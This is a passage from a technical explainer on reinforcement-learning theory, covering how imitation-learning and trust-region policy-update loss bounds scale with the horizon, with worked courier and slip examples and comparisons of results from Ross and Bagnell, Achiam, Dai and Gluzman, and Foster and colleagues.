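
cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × e.

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the copy's cost is (1 − eT) × (the expert's cost) + T² × e. If the expert's cost is zero, the copy's cost equals the upper limit.

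The formula gives the exact expected loss for a copy that makes all its mistakes at the first decision. An average error rate of e over T steps allows an error rate of eT at step one and none afterwards. With probability eT, the copy goes wrong there and loses 1 at each of the T steps. For T = 100 and e = 0.001, it has a 10% chance of losing 100, so its expected loss is 10. Our slipping policy has the same average error rate but loses 4.9, because its mistakes come later on average. For T = 1,000 and the same e, the copy can go wrong at step one every time and lose all 1,000.

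The same arrangement explains why the discounted bound is vacuous at an average TV of 1 − g. The first decision has a weight of 1 − g in the visitation distribution. Suppose a policy always disagrees with the reference at that decision but matches it on the rest of the reference's path. The other decisions then add nothing to the average TV, so it is only 1 − g, but the policy may lose the whole return.

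An earlier example, by Kääriäinen, involves predicting a sequence in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell give the expected number of mistakes as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2.

This formula gives the number of mistakes for a predictor that repeats its last output, right or wrong, but switches between right and wrong with probability e at each step. A second error therefore undoes the first, unlike in the slip example. This makes little difference over short runs, because two errors in the same run are rare. With e = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

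These are worst cases, but engineers have run into compounding errors. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person driving. It predicted the person's steering almost as well on new recordings as on the ones it had learned from, yet it left the road three or four times per lap, and more training data did not solve the problem. A small steering error took the car away from the middle of the road. The screen then looked unlike most of the recordings, and the program steered even worse. An error rate measured on the person's own driving can't reveal this decline. The decline is also missing from the slip example, where the new policy doesn't get worse after a slip because nothing it does then matters.

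Falls per lap don't measure how the loss grows with the length of a run. Xu and colleagues came closer to testing this by training policies for three simulated walking and hopping robots from 25 expert trajectories each, then comparing the returns at several discount factors. As the discount factor rose, the gap between the learned policy and the expert grew much faster for behavioural cloning than for methods that also trained in the simulator, especially on the one-legged hopper. Some growth is unavoidable because returns themselves increase with the effective horizon, so the useful evidence is the difference between methods. That difference fits the theory but doesn't establish that the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

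T stands for how long one mistake can keep affecting the run, and Bagnell also advises against taking it to be simply the number of decisions. For a courier who is back on the usual route two junctions after a mistake, T may be much shorter than a whole shift.

### Limits per step and limits per run

The loss can grow with the square of the horizon when the divergence at each step stays the same as the run gets longer. In the slip example, the TV between the two trajectory distributions is the probability of at least one slip. With a limit of 0.001 per step, this probability can rise from 9.5% over 100 steps to 63% over 1,000.

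Now suppose we limit the divergence between whole runs instead. The entire run then counts as one decision, so by the single-decision bound, the loss is at most the trajectory TV times the range of the return. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, that range is H. With a trajectory TV of 0.1, the new policy loses at most a tenth of the highest possible return, however long the run is. The loss can still grow in proportion to H, but only because the highest possible return does.

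The trajectory TV is at most the sum of the average disagreements at each step, so if the TV per step is e, the trajectory TV is at most H × e. Multiplying by the range H again gives a limit on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon, H² × e, the same form as Ross and Bagnell's limit.

To keep the same trajectory TV over a longer run, the policy has to stay closer to the reference at each step. If the run grows from 100 steps to 1,000, the slip probability must fall from 0.001 to about 0.0001. The policy then loses 48 out of 1,000, almost the same share as the 4.9 out of 100 it lost in the shorter run.

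By the chain rule, the KL over a whole trajectory is the sum of the expected KLs at each step. In the slip example, the KL from new to reference is infinite because the reference never slips, but the KL from reference to new is about 0.001 nats per step. Over 100 steps this adds up to 0.1 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the loss to 22% of the range of the return. Over 1,000 steps the total is 1 nat and the limit is 71%. Over 10,000 steps the total is 10 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit.

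A KL of 0.001 in a training log is therefore ambiguous until we know whether it is the total for a run or an average per step. If it is the total for a run of 10,000 steps, the loss is at most 2.2% of the range. If it is an average per step, the policy could be the one in the last row of the table, which loses 90% of its return.

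## What trust-region guarantees promise about losses

The bounds for long runs assume that any change of policy might make outcomes worse, but runs of the current policy usually show which actions turned out better than average. Trust-region methods use this information to choose the policy with the largest estimated gain among those close to the current one (the trust region). The reference policy is therefore the one that collected the latest data, and it changes with every update.

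### The surrogate and its error

The estimated gain is the surrogate. In each state, the new policy has an expected advantage, which is the average advantage, under the old policy, of the actions that the new policy would take there. The surrogate averages this over the states that the old policy visits and multiplies by the effective horizon:

surrogate = 1/(1 − g) × average expected advantage over the old policy's states.

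The performance difference lemma gives the true change in return by the same formula as the surrogate, but with the new policy's states in place of the old policy's. The surrogate can therefore be wrong only if the two policies visit states at different frequencies. The courier meets three bad junctions per shift in the old logs but five under the new policy, so the surrogate is −$3 and the true change is −$5.

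If "visits" means the share of decisions made in a state, the error is

true change − surrogate = 1/(1 − g) × Σ (new visits − old visits) × expected advantage.

Both factors in the sum are small when the policies are close. A policy has no average advantage over itself, so the expected advantage is zero wherever the two policies agree, and elsewhere it is at most proportional to the TV. The shift in visits is also at most proportional to the TV, so if the TV is small in every state, halving it cuts the error to about a quarter. Schulman and colleagues explain this with two policies that share their random draws. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement in a run, so an error requires at least two disagreements.

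The policy that slips into a state without rewards is an example of this pattern. With g = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the reference policy's return is 100.

| Slip probability | Loss according to the surrogate | Actual loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.0098 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

The surrogate counts a loss of 100 for every slip, although only the first slip in a run causes any loss. It overstates the loss in this example but understates it in the courier's case.

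### The two bounds and their constants

Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015 that

true change ≥ surrogate − 4g × Amax/(1 − g)² × (largest TV)²,

where Amax is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and the largest TV is the one in the state where the policies differ most. Two years later, Achiam and colleagues proved that

true change ≥ surrogate − 2g × Emax/(1 − g)² × average TV,

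where Emax is the largest absolute expected advantage in any state, and the average runs over the old policy's states. Once we rescale the visitation weights of Schulman and colleagues to sum to 1, both papers have the same surrogate.

In the second bound, 1/(1 − g) turns an average per decision into a total for the run, g/(1 − g) limits the shift in visited states, and 2 × Emax takes the place of the range R. Replacing the average TV with the largest, and Emax with its upper limit of 2 × Amax × the largest TV, gives the first bound.

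In the slip example, Amax is 100. At a slip probability of 0.001, the first bound allows an error of 3.96, about four times the actual error. The bound is larger by this factor because it covers advantages of both signs, while a slip can only do harm.

Both bounds also have KL versions. Schulman and colleagues replace the squared TV with the KL at the worst state. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from their bound but states Pinsker's inequality with the factor of ½ that they left out. Including this factor halves their penalty. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the KL can run in either direction. Achiam and colleagues replace the average TV with √(average KL/2).

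The average TV is much easier to measure than the largest, but it can miss large divergences in states the reference never visits. Suppose the reference earns 1 at every decision, and at each decision the new policy turns into a side street with probability 0.001. The reference would lose nothing by turning, because it would drive out again and keep earning. The new policy always drives into a ford at the end of the street and earns nothing more. The reference never visits the street, so the data don't include the ford. The surrogate is zero and the average TV is only 0.001, but the loss is 9.0 out of 100.

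The penalty of Achiam and colleagues covers this loss, since Emax is 100 in the side street, but the penalty is 1,980. The direct bound from the previous section, which ignores the surrogate, limits the same loss to 10. Whenever the surrogate is zero, the newer bound is tighter than the direct one only if g × Emax is smaller than the largest possible reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and g = 0.99, Emax could be as high as 200.

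The guarantee therefore requires bounded advantages. Bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 ensure this, but advantages may be unbounded if rewards depend on a backlog that can grow without limit. Even when Emax is finite, finding it requires searching every state, including states that neither policy has visited. *Align and Filter* (2026) describes Emax as challenging to evaluate.

### Promise of improvement

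If the surrogate exceeds the penalty, the return can't fall. Schulman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that maximises the surrogate minus the penalty at each update. The old policy scores zero on this objective, so the policy that maximises it scores at least zero, and its true return is at least as high as the old policy's.

These guarantees allow only tiny steps. With g = 0.99 and Amax = 1, the penalty in their KL version is 39,600 per nat. Suppose that in every state, moving probability to the best action gains 1 per unit of probability moved. The TV version of the objective is then highest when the policy moves 0.0013 of its probability in each state, which guarantees a gain of 0.063 on a scale where returns can range from −100 to 100. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same step size as a general limit, (1 − g)/(8g), and notes that it shrinks to zero as g approaches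 1, so without discounting the region contains only the old policy.

The bound with the average TV isn't much less restrictive. The average expected advantage can't exceed Emax, so the surrogate can exceed the penalty only if the average TV is below (1 − g)/(2g), or about 0.005 at g = 0.99. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016), an earlier version of this work, replaces Emax with Amax so that the penalty coefficient no longer depends on the new policy. But the expected advantage in any state is at most 2 × Amax × TV, and the penalty is g/(1 − g) times that limit. When g is above ½, the penalty therefore outweighs any possible gain, and the guaranteed update leaves the policy unchanged.

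These guarantees assume that the advantages are exact. Achiam also proves that if the estimates are wrong by up to c, we have to subtract a further 2c/(1 − g) × average TV. This term shrinks only in proportion to the TV, so taking small steps doesn't make up for bad estimates. In the example with the gain of 0.063, an error of 0.25 in the advantages is enough to cancel the whole guarantee.

### Promise of a limited loss

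Practical methods drop the penalty and maximise the surrogate under a limit d on the average KL. The old policy is in the region and has a surrogate of zero, so the chosen policy's surrogate can't be negative. Achiam and colleagues conclude that

loss from one update ≤ √(2d) × g × Emax/(1 − g)².

For d = 0.01, g = 0.99 and Emax = 1, the bound on the loss is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is about seven times the largest possible loss and rules nothing out. It becomes informative only when the KL limit d is below about 0.0002, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 2 requires a d of about 0.00000002.

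The formula also requires that the update maximised the surrogate, or at least did not make it negative. An arbitrary policy in the region can lose a further Emax/(1 − g), which is 100 here, through changes that the old data would have shown to be harmful.

### Promise of a limited overshoot

Achiam and colleagues also apply the bound to costs with a limit, such as the courier's parking fines. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), requires the old policy's cost plus the surrogate for the cost to stay within the limit. The true cost can still exceed the limit if the surrogate is too low, but the same formula, with Emax computed for the cost, bounds the excess.

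The experiments used a discount factor of g = 0.995 and a KL limit of 0.01. With these values, the guarantee allows the total discounted cost to exceed its limit by up to about 5,600 × Emax. The cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 200 under any policy, so with a limit of 10 the guarantee rules nothing out unless Emax is below about 0.034.

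In principle, designers can avoid the overshoot by adding the penalty to the estimated cost before comparing it with the limit. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this for the highest cost at any single step of a run. The penalty in its bound includes a factor of H + 1, where H is the horizon, so on long runs it can leave the policy very little room to change.

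### Why larger steps often work

Schulman and colleagues wrote that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their experiments used a KL limit of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99. That limit allows an average TV of 0.07, more than 50 times the guaranteed step in our example. Their method still learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient that they tuned failed to make the robots hop or walk forward.

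The success suggests that worst cases are rare in such tasks. The bound has to cover a policy whose every departure from the old one leads to a new kind of state, where it does as badly as possible and never recovers. But a simulated robot that leans a little further forward usually ends up in a state much like the old ones. The learning curves average five runs, so a bad update in one run could be hidden, and they don't show how often to expect one elsewhere. The software also shortened each step until the estimated surrogate improved and the KL limit held. This check isn't part of the theorem, and without it some steps caused a catastrophic drop in performance.

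CPO kept costs close to their limits in every task that Achiam and colleagues tried. The guarantee can't explain this, because it allows an overshoot in the thousands. Feedback is a more likely explanation. Each update starts from a fresh estimate of the current policy's cost, and when that cost is too far over the limit, the program takes a step purely to reduce it. In most of the tasks, the researchers also built in a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state to the cost.

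The surrogate can also become unreliable while training continues to succeed. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the surrogate with the true return in simulated robot tasks. The two agreed fairly well early in training. Later, with the usual sample of about 2,000 state-action pairs, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. With far more samples, the surrogate became much more accurate for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, but not for PPO. On a walking task, the learned value function, on which the surrogate's advantages depend, was off by about 50%. The policies kept improving anyway, so rising returns are poor evidence that the conditions of the theorem hold.

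Tighter control of the divergence doesn't necessarily improve results. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) measured the KL from new to old policies over a million training steps. TRPO stayed at its limit of 0.01, and PPO often exceeded that threshold. The paper's own method allowed somewhat larger divergences than TRPO but reached higher final returns.

### Many small steps

Each guarantee compares a policy only with the one just before it. If a robot's actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, an update with a KL of 0.01 nats shifts the mean by 0.14 standard deviations. The robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues used 200 updates. If all 200 went in the same direction, the mean would shift by 28 standard deviations and the KL from the first policy would be 400 nats. Even if they went in unrelated directions, the KL would add up to about 2 nats, and at that level Pinsker's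 inequality no longer limits the loss at a single decision.

The effect of this drift depends on the type of guarantee. If every update satisfies the improvement condition, the return never falls below that of the first policy, however far the last one has moved. Worst-case losses, however, add up. *TeamTR* (2026) proves a bound for a team of language-model agents that train one after another, with a penalty that includes the sum of the square roots of the KL limits. By the same reasoning, if each of 200 updates could lose up to 1,400, the bound on the total loss is 280,000. The overshoot of a cost limit doesn't accumulate this way if each update starts from an accurate measurement of the current cost and can still find a policy that meets the constraint.

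Trust-region guarantees don't cover outcomes that nobody measures. A courier may get faster with every policy update but also handle parcels a little more roughly each time. Only a limit on divergence from the courier's original policy would restrict the total damage.

The surrogate comes from the latest policy's data, and *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) notes that a constraint around some other policy, such as the first, generally breaks the improvement guarantee. A designer who wants both that guarantee and a limit on drift from the first policy needs two constraints, one around the latest policy and one around the first.

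Some methods move the reference on purpose. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem in which the original model produces a best response at least once in six tries on average. A standard training method, with or without a KL penalty towards that model, at first makes the best response exponentially rarer while the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy avoids this, and Huang and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind reach nearly optimal policies efficiently. Their small steps keep training manageable, but the resets give up closeness to the original model.

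### A guarantee for more than the average

The trust-region bounds so far concern expected returns, so they allow an update to raise the average while making bad runs worse. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, try to control the bad runs by maximising

mean return − k × variance of the return,

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality shows that a run falls below this level with probability at most 1/(k² × variance + 1). If the mean is 100, the variance is 100 and k is 0.3, at least 90% of runs return 70 or more.

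They prove that the level never falls from one update to the next, assuming bounded rewards. The proof combines Achiam and colleagues' lower bound on the mean with a new upper bound on the variance. The new bound adds the average variance from each starting state to the variance between starting states.

A higher level doesn't always mean that bad runs improve, because the share of runs it covers also depends on the variance. If an update lowers the mean from 100 to 71 and the variance from 100 to 1, the level rises from 70 to 70.7, so the theorem allows the update. But the inequality guarantees only that 8% of runs reach the new level, and the return it guarantees for 90% of runs falls from 70 to 68. Zhao and colleagues use the smallest variance of any policy to get one confidence figure for all policies, so that figure is close to zero if any policy has almost constant returns.

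The practical algorithm departs from the theorem much as TRPO does. It replaces the KL penalties with a limit on the average KL, treats two theoretical constants as settings to tune, and averages over states instead of taking the maximum. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 62 Atari games and 12 simulated robot tasks against TRPO, PPO and an older method. Late in training, it had the best worst-case rewards in 9 of the robot tasks and 27 of the games, compared with 20 games for PPO and 10 for TRPO. It also had the highest average reward in 29 games and 9 robot tasks, so in these tests its better worst-case rewards generally did not come at the expense of the average.

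## When a longer horizon does not weaken the bound

The worst cases for long runs combine a fixed chance of deviating at every step with deviations that spoil every step after them. In many systems, though, deviations wear off. A courier who takes a wrong turn is usually back at familiar junctions within minutes, and a simulated robot that leans too far often straightens up. The loss can then grow in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. Growth can also be proportional when deviations never wear off, provided that the limit on divergence applies to whole runs.

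### Systems that forget

Suppose we record only which side of a river the courier's van is on at each decision. Under a fast policy, the van has a 25% chance of crossing at every decision, and under a slow one, a 0.5% chance. If two vans start on opposite sides, their probabilities of being on the north bank initially differ by 1. Under the fast policy, this difference halves at every decision, so the differences add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Under the slow policy, the difference shrinks by only 1% per decision, and the total is 100.

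This total is the ergodicity coefficient, which Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, put in place of the effective horizon. In a larger system, we take two starting states, compare the expected discounted number of visits to every state, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. The coefficient is the largest result for any pair of starting states. They prove that

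TV between visitation distributions ≤ g × coefficient × average TV between the policies,

where the coefficient is that of the new policy. A deviation puts the van in a different next state, and the coefficient limits how many later visits this can redirect. The older bound has 1/(1 − g) in the same place, as if a deviation redirected every later visit.

For two states, the coefficient is 1/(1 − g × (1 − a − b)), where a and b are the probabilities of moving from each state to the other.

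| g | 1/(1 − g) | Fast policy (25%) | Slow policy (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 91 |
| approaching 1 | no limit | 2 | 100 |

The same small change in policy can therefore have very different effects. Suppose the new policy raises the probability of crossing from north to south by one percentage point. The van's long-run share of decisions on the south bank then rises from 50% to 51% if the reference is the fast policy, and from 50% to 75% if it is the slow policy. The bound is exact in both cases.

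To turn the bound on visits into a bound on lost reward, we add the effect of different actions in the same states, as before. The loss per decision is at most the range of a single reward times (g × coefficient + 1) times the average TV. With rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 2 and an average TV of 0.001, the new policy loses at most 0.3% of the range per decision, however long it runs. The older bound is already vacuous at g = 0.999.

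Dai and Gluzman's main theorem is a trust-region bound that makes the same replacement. Zhang and Ross (2021) prove in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that the older trust-region guarantees, when stated per decision, go to minus infinity as g approaches 1. The new penalty stays finite because the advantages also approach finite limits.

Zhang and Ross use Kemeny's constant instead of the ergodicity coefficient. Kemeny's constant is the expected number of steps to reach a target state chosen at random, with each state's probability equal to its long-run share of visits. It does not depend on where the run starts. Under the fast policy, a van on the north bank takes an average of 2 steps to return to the north bank and 4 to reach the south bank, so the constant is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. The factor in their bound is the constant minus 1, which is 2 for the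 fast policy and 100 for the slow policy, the same as the ergodicity coefficients.

With more states, the ergodicity coefficient and the factor from Kemeny's constant can differ a lot. If a system jumps to one of 1,000 states uniformly at random at every step, its next state doesn't depend on its current one, and its ergodicity coefficient is 1. But reaching a particular state takes about 1,000 steps on average, so the factor from Kemeny's constant is 999. Dai and Gluzman prove that no smaller number depending only on the new policy's transitions could replace their ergodicity coefficient in the undiscounted version of the bound.

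To bound the fall in reward per decision after one trust-region update, Zhang and Ross multiply their factor by √(2d) and by the largest average absolute advantage in any state, where d is the limit on the average KL. If d = 0.01 and the average absolute advantage is at most 1 in every state, the bound is 0.28 with the fast policy's factor and 14 with the slow policy's. A bound of 14 is useless if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

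Either factor can be hard to find, because the chain belongs to the new policy, which perhaps nobody has run yet, and computing the factor exactly takes all the transition probabilities. If the TV is limited in every state, the same proof works with the two policies swapped, so the reference policy's coefficient can be used instead. Dai and Gluzman also give a cruder limit on the coefficient that doesn't grow with the number of states. For example, if there is at least a 50% chance that the system is back in its starting mix of states ten decisions after any state, the coefficient is at most 40 as g approaches 1.

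### Why traps break the argument

A trap is a set of states that the system can't leave. If one van starts in a trap and another starts outside it, and the policy never leads into the trap, the difference between them never shrinks, and without discounting the coefficient is infinite. Both papers therefore assume that under each policy the system eventually settles into a single long-run pattern, wherever it started. Zhang and Ross's version with Kemeny's constant also requires that every state can be reached from every other.

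Otherwise, a longer horizon can weaken the bound until it rules nothing out, as with the policy that slips into a state without rewards. If the policy slips with probability 0.001 per step, its undiscounted coefficient is 1,000. Multiplying that by a TV of 0.001 gives a limit of 1, so the bound allows every long-run visit to move to the state without rewards. All of them do move there, because the policy eventually slips. If the slip is ten times rarer, the coefficient is ten times larger, so the limit is still 1.

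Zhang and Ross trained simulated robots to run. A fall is normally a trap, because it ends the trial for good. During training, they removed the trap by putting a fallen robot back in a random starting state, with a penalty of 100 points. In tests, a fall still ended the trial. On the hardest task, a humanoid, all ten policies trained for average reward stayed upright for 10,000 steps, while the median trial of a policy trained by ordinary TRPO lasted about 450. This is good evidence for training on long-run reward but weak evidence about the bound, because the algorithm used a tuned step size instead of Kemeny's constant.

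### Mistakes the reference could repair

A mistake may also do little damage because the reference policy could correct it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the recoverability parameter, here written m, as the largest loss in return that one wrong action can cause in any state if the reference makes all later decisions. For a courier who can rejoin the route after any wrong turn, m may be a few dollars. In the slip example, m is the whole return, because the reference can't escape from the bad state either.

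By the performance difference lemma, the loss is minus the expected sum of the reference's advantages along a run of the new policy. If the reference has one fixed action in each state, every agreement contributes zero and every disagreement at most m. So

outcome loss ≤ m × expected number of disagreements in a run of the new policy.

If the two policies disagree with probability at most e in every state, the expected loss is at most m × e × H. With m = $10 and e = 0.001, the courier's expected loss is at most $1 over 100 junctions and $10 over 1,000.

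The condition "in every state" is essential. Suppose a slip loses one point and leads to a side street, where the reference would turn back at once and lose nothing more. The new policy slips with probability 0.001 at each step on the main road, but it never turns back, and it loses another point for each further step in the side street. No single action loses more than one point if the reference acts from then on, so m is 1. Yet over 100 steps the new policy loses 4.9 points on average, the same as if the street had no exit. As with the ford, the problem does not show up in the states the reference visits.

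This is the reason to collect corrections on the states the learner itself reaches. In DAgger, the imitation-learning method of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, the learner acts while the expert labels each state with the right action. Training then targets the disagreements counted in the formula.

Forgetting implies a form of recoverability. If the reference's ergodicity coefficient is 2 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting from a worse state lowers the total reward by at most 2. The wrong action itself can lose at most 1 more, so m is at most 3. Recoverability does not imply forgetting, however. If both banks of the river give equal rewards, being on the wrong one loses nothing, even if the van crosses only once in 200 decisions.

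### Closeness over whole runs

Foster and colleagues' main results need neither forgetting nor recoverability. They assume that the total reward in a run lies between 0 and R, and they measure the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions. Call this distance S. (They leave out the factor of ½, so S is twice the quantity defined at the start.) If the reference is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state, then for any new policy

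outcome loss ≤ 4R × S.

The horizon does not appear explicitly in the bound, but R can depend on it. If a run can earn only one point, for a correct final answer, R is 1 whether the run has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, R equals the horizon, and the bound grows in proportion to it.

The proof uses the probability that the policies disagree at least once in a run. Suppose one policy chooses the actions, and at every state we also draw the action the other would have taken. The probability of a given run without disagreement is the product of the transition probabilities and both policies' probabilities for each action taken. This product is the same whichever policy chooses the actions, so the probability of at least one disagreement is also the same. We can therefore measure it on the reference's runs, without an extra factor for the shift in visited states. Runs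 without disagreement contribute equally to both expected returns, and the others can lower the return by at most R, so the loss is at most R times the probability of at least one disagreement.

A deterministic reference never produces a run containing a disagreement. If such a run has probability p under the new policy, it adds (√p − √0)² = p to S. The probability of a disagreement under the new policy is therefore at most S. This direct argument improves the paper's constant from 4 to 1.

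For a deterministic reference, the probability of a disagreement is also the trajectory TV, so this is the familiar R × TV bound for whole runs. Foster and colleagues say themselves that their theorem would be trivial in that form. Their contribution is the squared Hellinger distance, because ordinary training controls it. Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which is the same as fitting the distribution of whole runs by maximum likelihood. If the program chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the reference, then with probability at least 1 − δ

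outcome loss ≤ 8R × ln(2 × number of policies/δ)/n,

where n is the number of recorded runs. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 1,000 runs limit the loss to 14% of R, and 10,000 runs limit it to 1.4%.

### References that act at random

A courier who takes the shortcut one time in ten disagrees with an identical courier on many junctions, so the probability of a disagreement is useless for random policies. Foster and colleagues prove a different bound for them:

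outcome loss ≤ √(6 × V × S) + c × R × ln(R/ε) × S + ε.

Here c is an unspecified constant and ε is any positive number below about 0.37. V is the expected sum of the squared advantages of the reference's actions over a run of the reference. It measures how much the reference's own random choices affect the return. V is zero for a deterministic reference and never exceeds the variance of the return.

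At our courier's junction the advantages are +$1 and −$9, so each junction adds 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9 to V, and a hundred such junctions add 900. Suppose the new courier takes the shortcut 11% of the time. The true loss is then $10 a shift. S is about 0.026, and the first term of the new bound is $12, while R × TV is about $130 because R is $1,000. But the second term of the new bound is more than $200 times the unknown constant. The second term shrinks in proportion to S and the first only with the square root of S, so the first becomes the larger term as the policies get closer.

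The proof starts from the sum of the reference's advantages along a run. Under the new policy, the average of this sum is the change in return. Under the reference, each advantage averages to zero given the run so far. The sum therefore also averages to zero, and the cross terms in its average square vanish, which leaves V. A version of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the difference between the two averages by the square root of S times the average squares under both policies.

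The average square under the new policy is the difficult part because the sum can in principle grow with the horizon, which would make the bound depend on the horizon again. Foster and colleagues show that under the reference the running sum rarely exceeds a modest multiple of R, and they stop adding terms in the rare runs where it does.

When every step can earn a point and the reference is random, the number of recorded runs needed for a given loss can grow with the square of the horizon, whatever algorithm is used. If the reference is deterministic, the number grows only in proportion to the horizon. The same is true for a random reference if no action has an advantage larger than some fixed size, because V then grows only in proportion to the horizon.

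### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training a neural network as an expert, recording its runs, and using the logarithmic loss to train a new network of the same design to copy it. They scaled rewards so that the expert earned about 1 at every horizon. If the theory holds, the gap between the expert's reward and the copy's shouldn't grow as runs get longer.

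In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for walking without falling. In Beamrider, an Atari game, the player chooses among nine actions and scores by destroying enemies. The horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps in both. For a given number of recorded runs, the copy's loss was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly as runs got longer in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because longer runs contain more examples to learn from.

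The language test gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets. Each completion had to be exactly H symbols long and close every bracket in the right order. A second model of the same design copied the first and scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of recordings fixed, the copy's loss rose with H. The loss also rose in a car-driving task with obstacles, but less sharply.

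Foster and colleagues attribute these increases to the difficulty of the task. Closing brackets over a longer string requires a more complex policy, so S should grow with H even though H does not appear in the bound. They show that the size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, grew with H, and much more for brackets than for the car. This supports their explanation only indirectly. Measuring S at each horizon would have tested it better.

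Walker2d is also weaker support than it looks, because its actions are continuous and a copy almost never repeats the expert's exact action. Taken literally, the trajectory TV is then 1, and the theorem gives no useful limit. The robot probably did well because small errors in its joint movements did little lasting harm. That is closer to recoverability than to the copy matching the expert over whole runs. In one training run, however, estimates of the Hellinger distance tracked the copy's reward closely, even though the squared-error training loss did not.

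### Why the quadratic lower bound still holds

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's example, in which the loss grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and Bagnell fix the average error per step, so over T steps both the fraction of runs with a disagreement and the points lost in each can grow with T. Foster and colleagues fix the fraction of runs with a disagreement, so only the total reward can grow with T.

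For a program that learns from n recorded runs, the fraction of bad runs is the better quantity to hold fixed. The older analysis limits the error per step to roughly 1/n, ignoring the number of candidate policies, and then multiplies by R × T. Both steps are tight, but for different problems. The error per step is as high as 1/n if mistakes bunch together. For example, the van might spend one day in n in an unfamiliar district and get every junction there wrong, but it then loses at most R on that day. The extra factor of T is needed only if each bad run contains a single wrong decision on the expert's path. The error per step is then only 1/(nT), so the factor of T cancels.

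The cancellation depends on using the same rule, or at least the same parameters, at every step, as language models do. If the program must learn a separate rule for each of T steps, the logarithm of the number of policies grows with T, and the loss can again grow with T². Expert corrections during training then help, because m replaces R in the guarantee. With shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of collecting corrections can do better in general than training without them, even if m is 1.

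We can compare the bounds using the policy that slips with probability 0.001 per step, over 100 steps worth one point each. The trajectory TV is 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, and S is 0.098.

| Effect of a slip | True loss | m × e × H | R × trajectory TV | 4R × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for the rest of the run | 4.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 39 |
| No reward for that step only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 39 |

If slips are permanent, R × TV is about twice the true loss, because it treats every slip as if it happened at the first step. If each slip affects only one step, R × TV is almost a hundred times too high. A single slip makes a run count as different in the trajectory TV, whatever happens next, so only the recoverability bound gets tighter when recovery is quick.

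### When the copy cannot match the reference

The horizon-free guarantee for training assumes that some available policy matches the reference exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when none does, for instance because a small model has to copy a large one. It constructs cases in which the best available model has an S of at most some small value, but training on the logarithmic loss picks a model whose S is larger by a factor proportional to the horizon. The bound on the loss in terms of S still holds in these cases, but training fails to make S small.

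Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a different estimator can keep this factor constant, but it requires solving an impractical optimisation problem. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to the length. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove most of this growth for a simple family of models. With only two possible tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor by any fixed multiple.

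The problem is worse with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound exponentially with the horizon even if the copy is as accurate as possible on the expert's states. Longer demonstrations don't help, and neither does scoring a run by its worst step instead of the sum over all its steps. A steering angle that is off by a hundredth of a degree counts as a complete disagreement in TV, so the trajectory bounds don't apply, and an unstable system can magnify the error at every step.

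*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable in such systems, because fitting the expert's recordings only guarantees that the copy matches the expert near the expert's own path. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) instead rounds actions to a finite set of values. The copy can then agree with the expert exactly, but the analysis must bound the error from rounding.

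## Bounds for long language-model outputs

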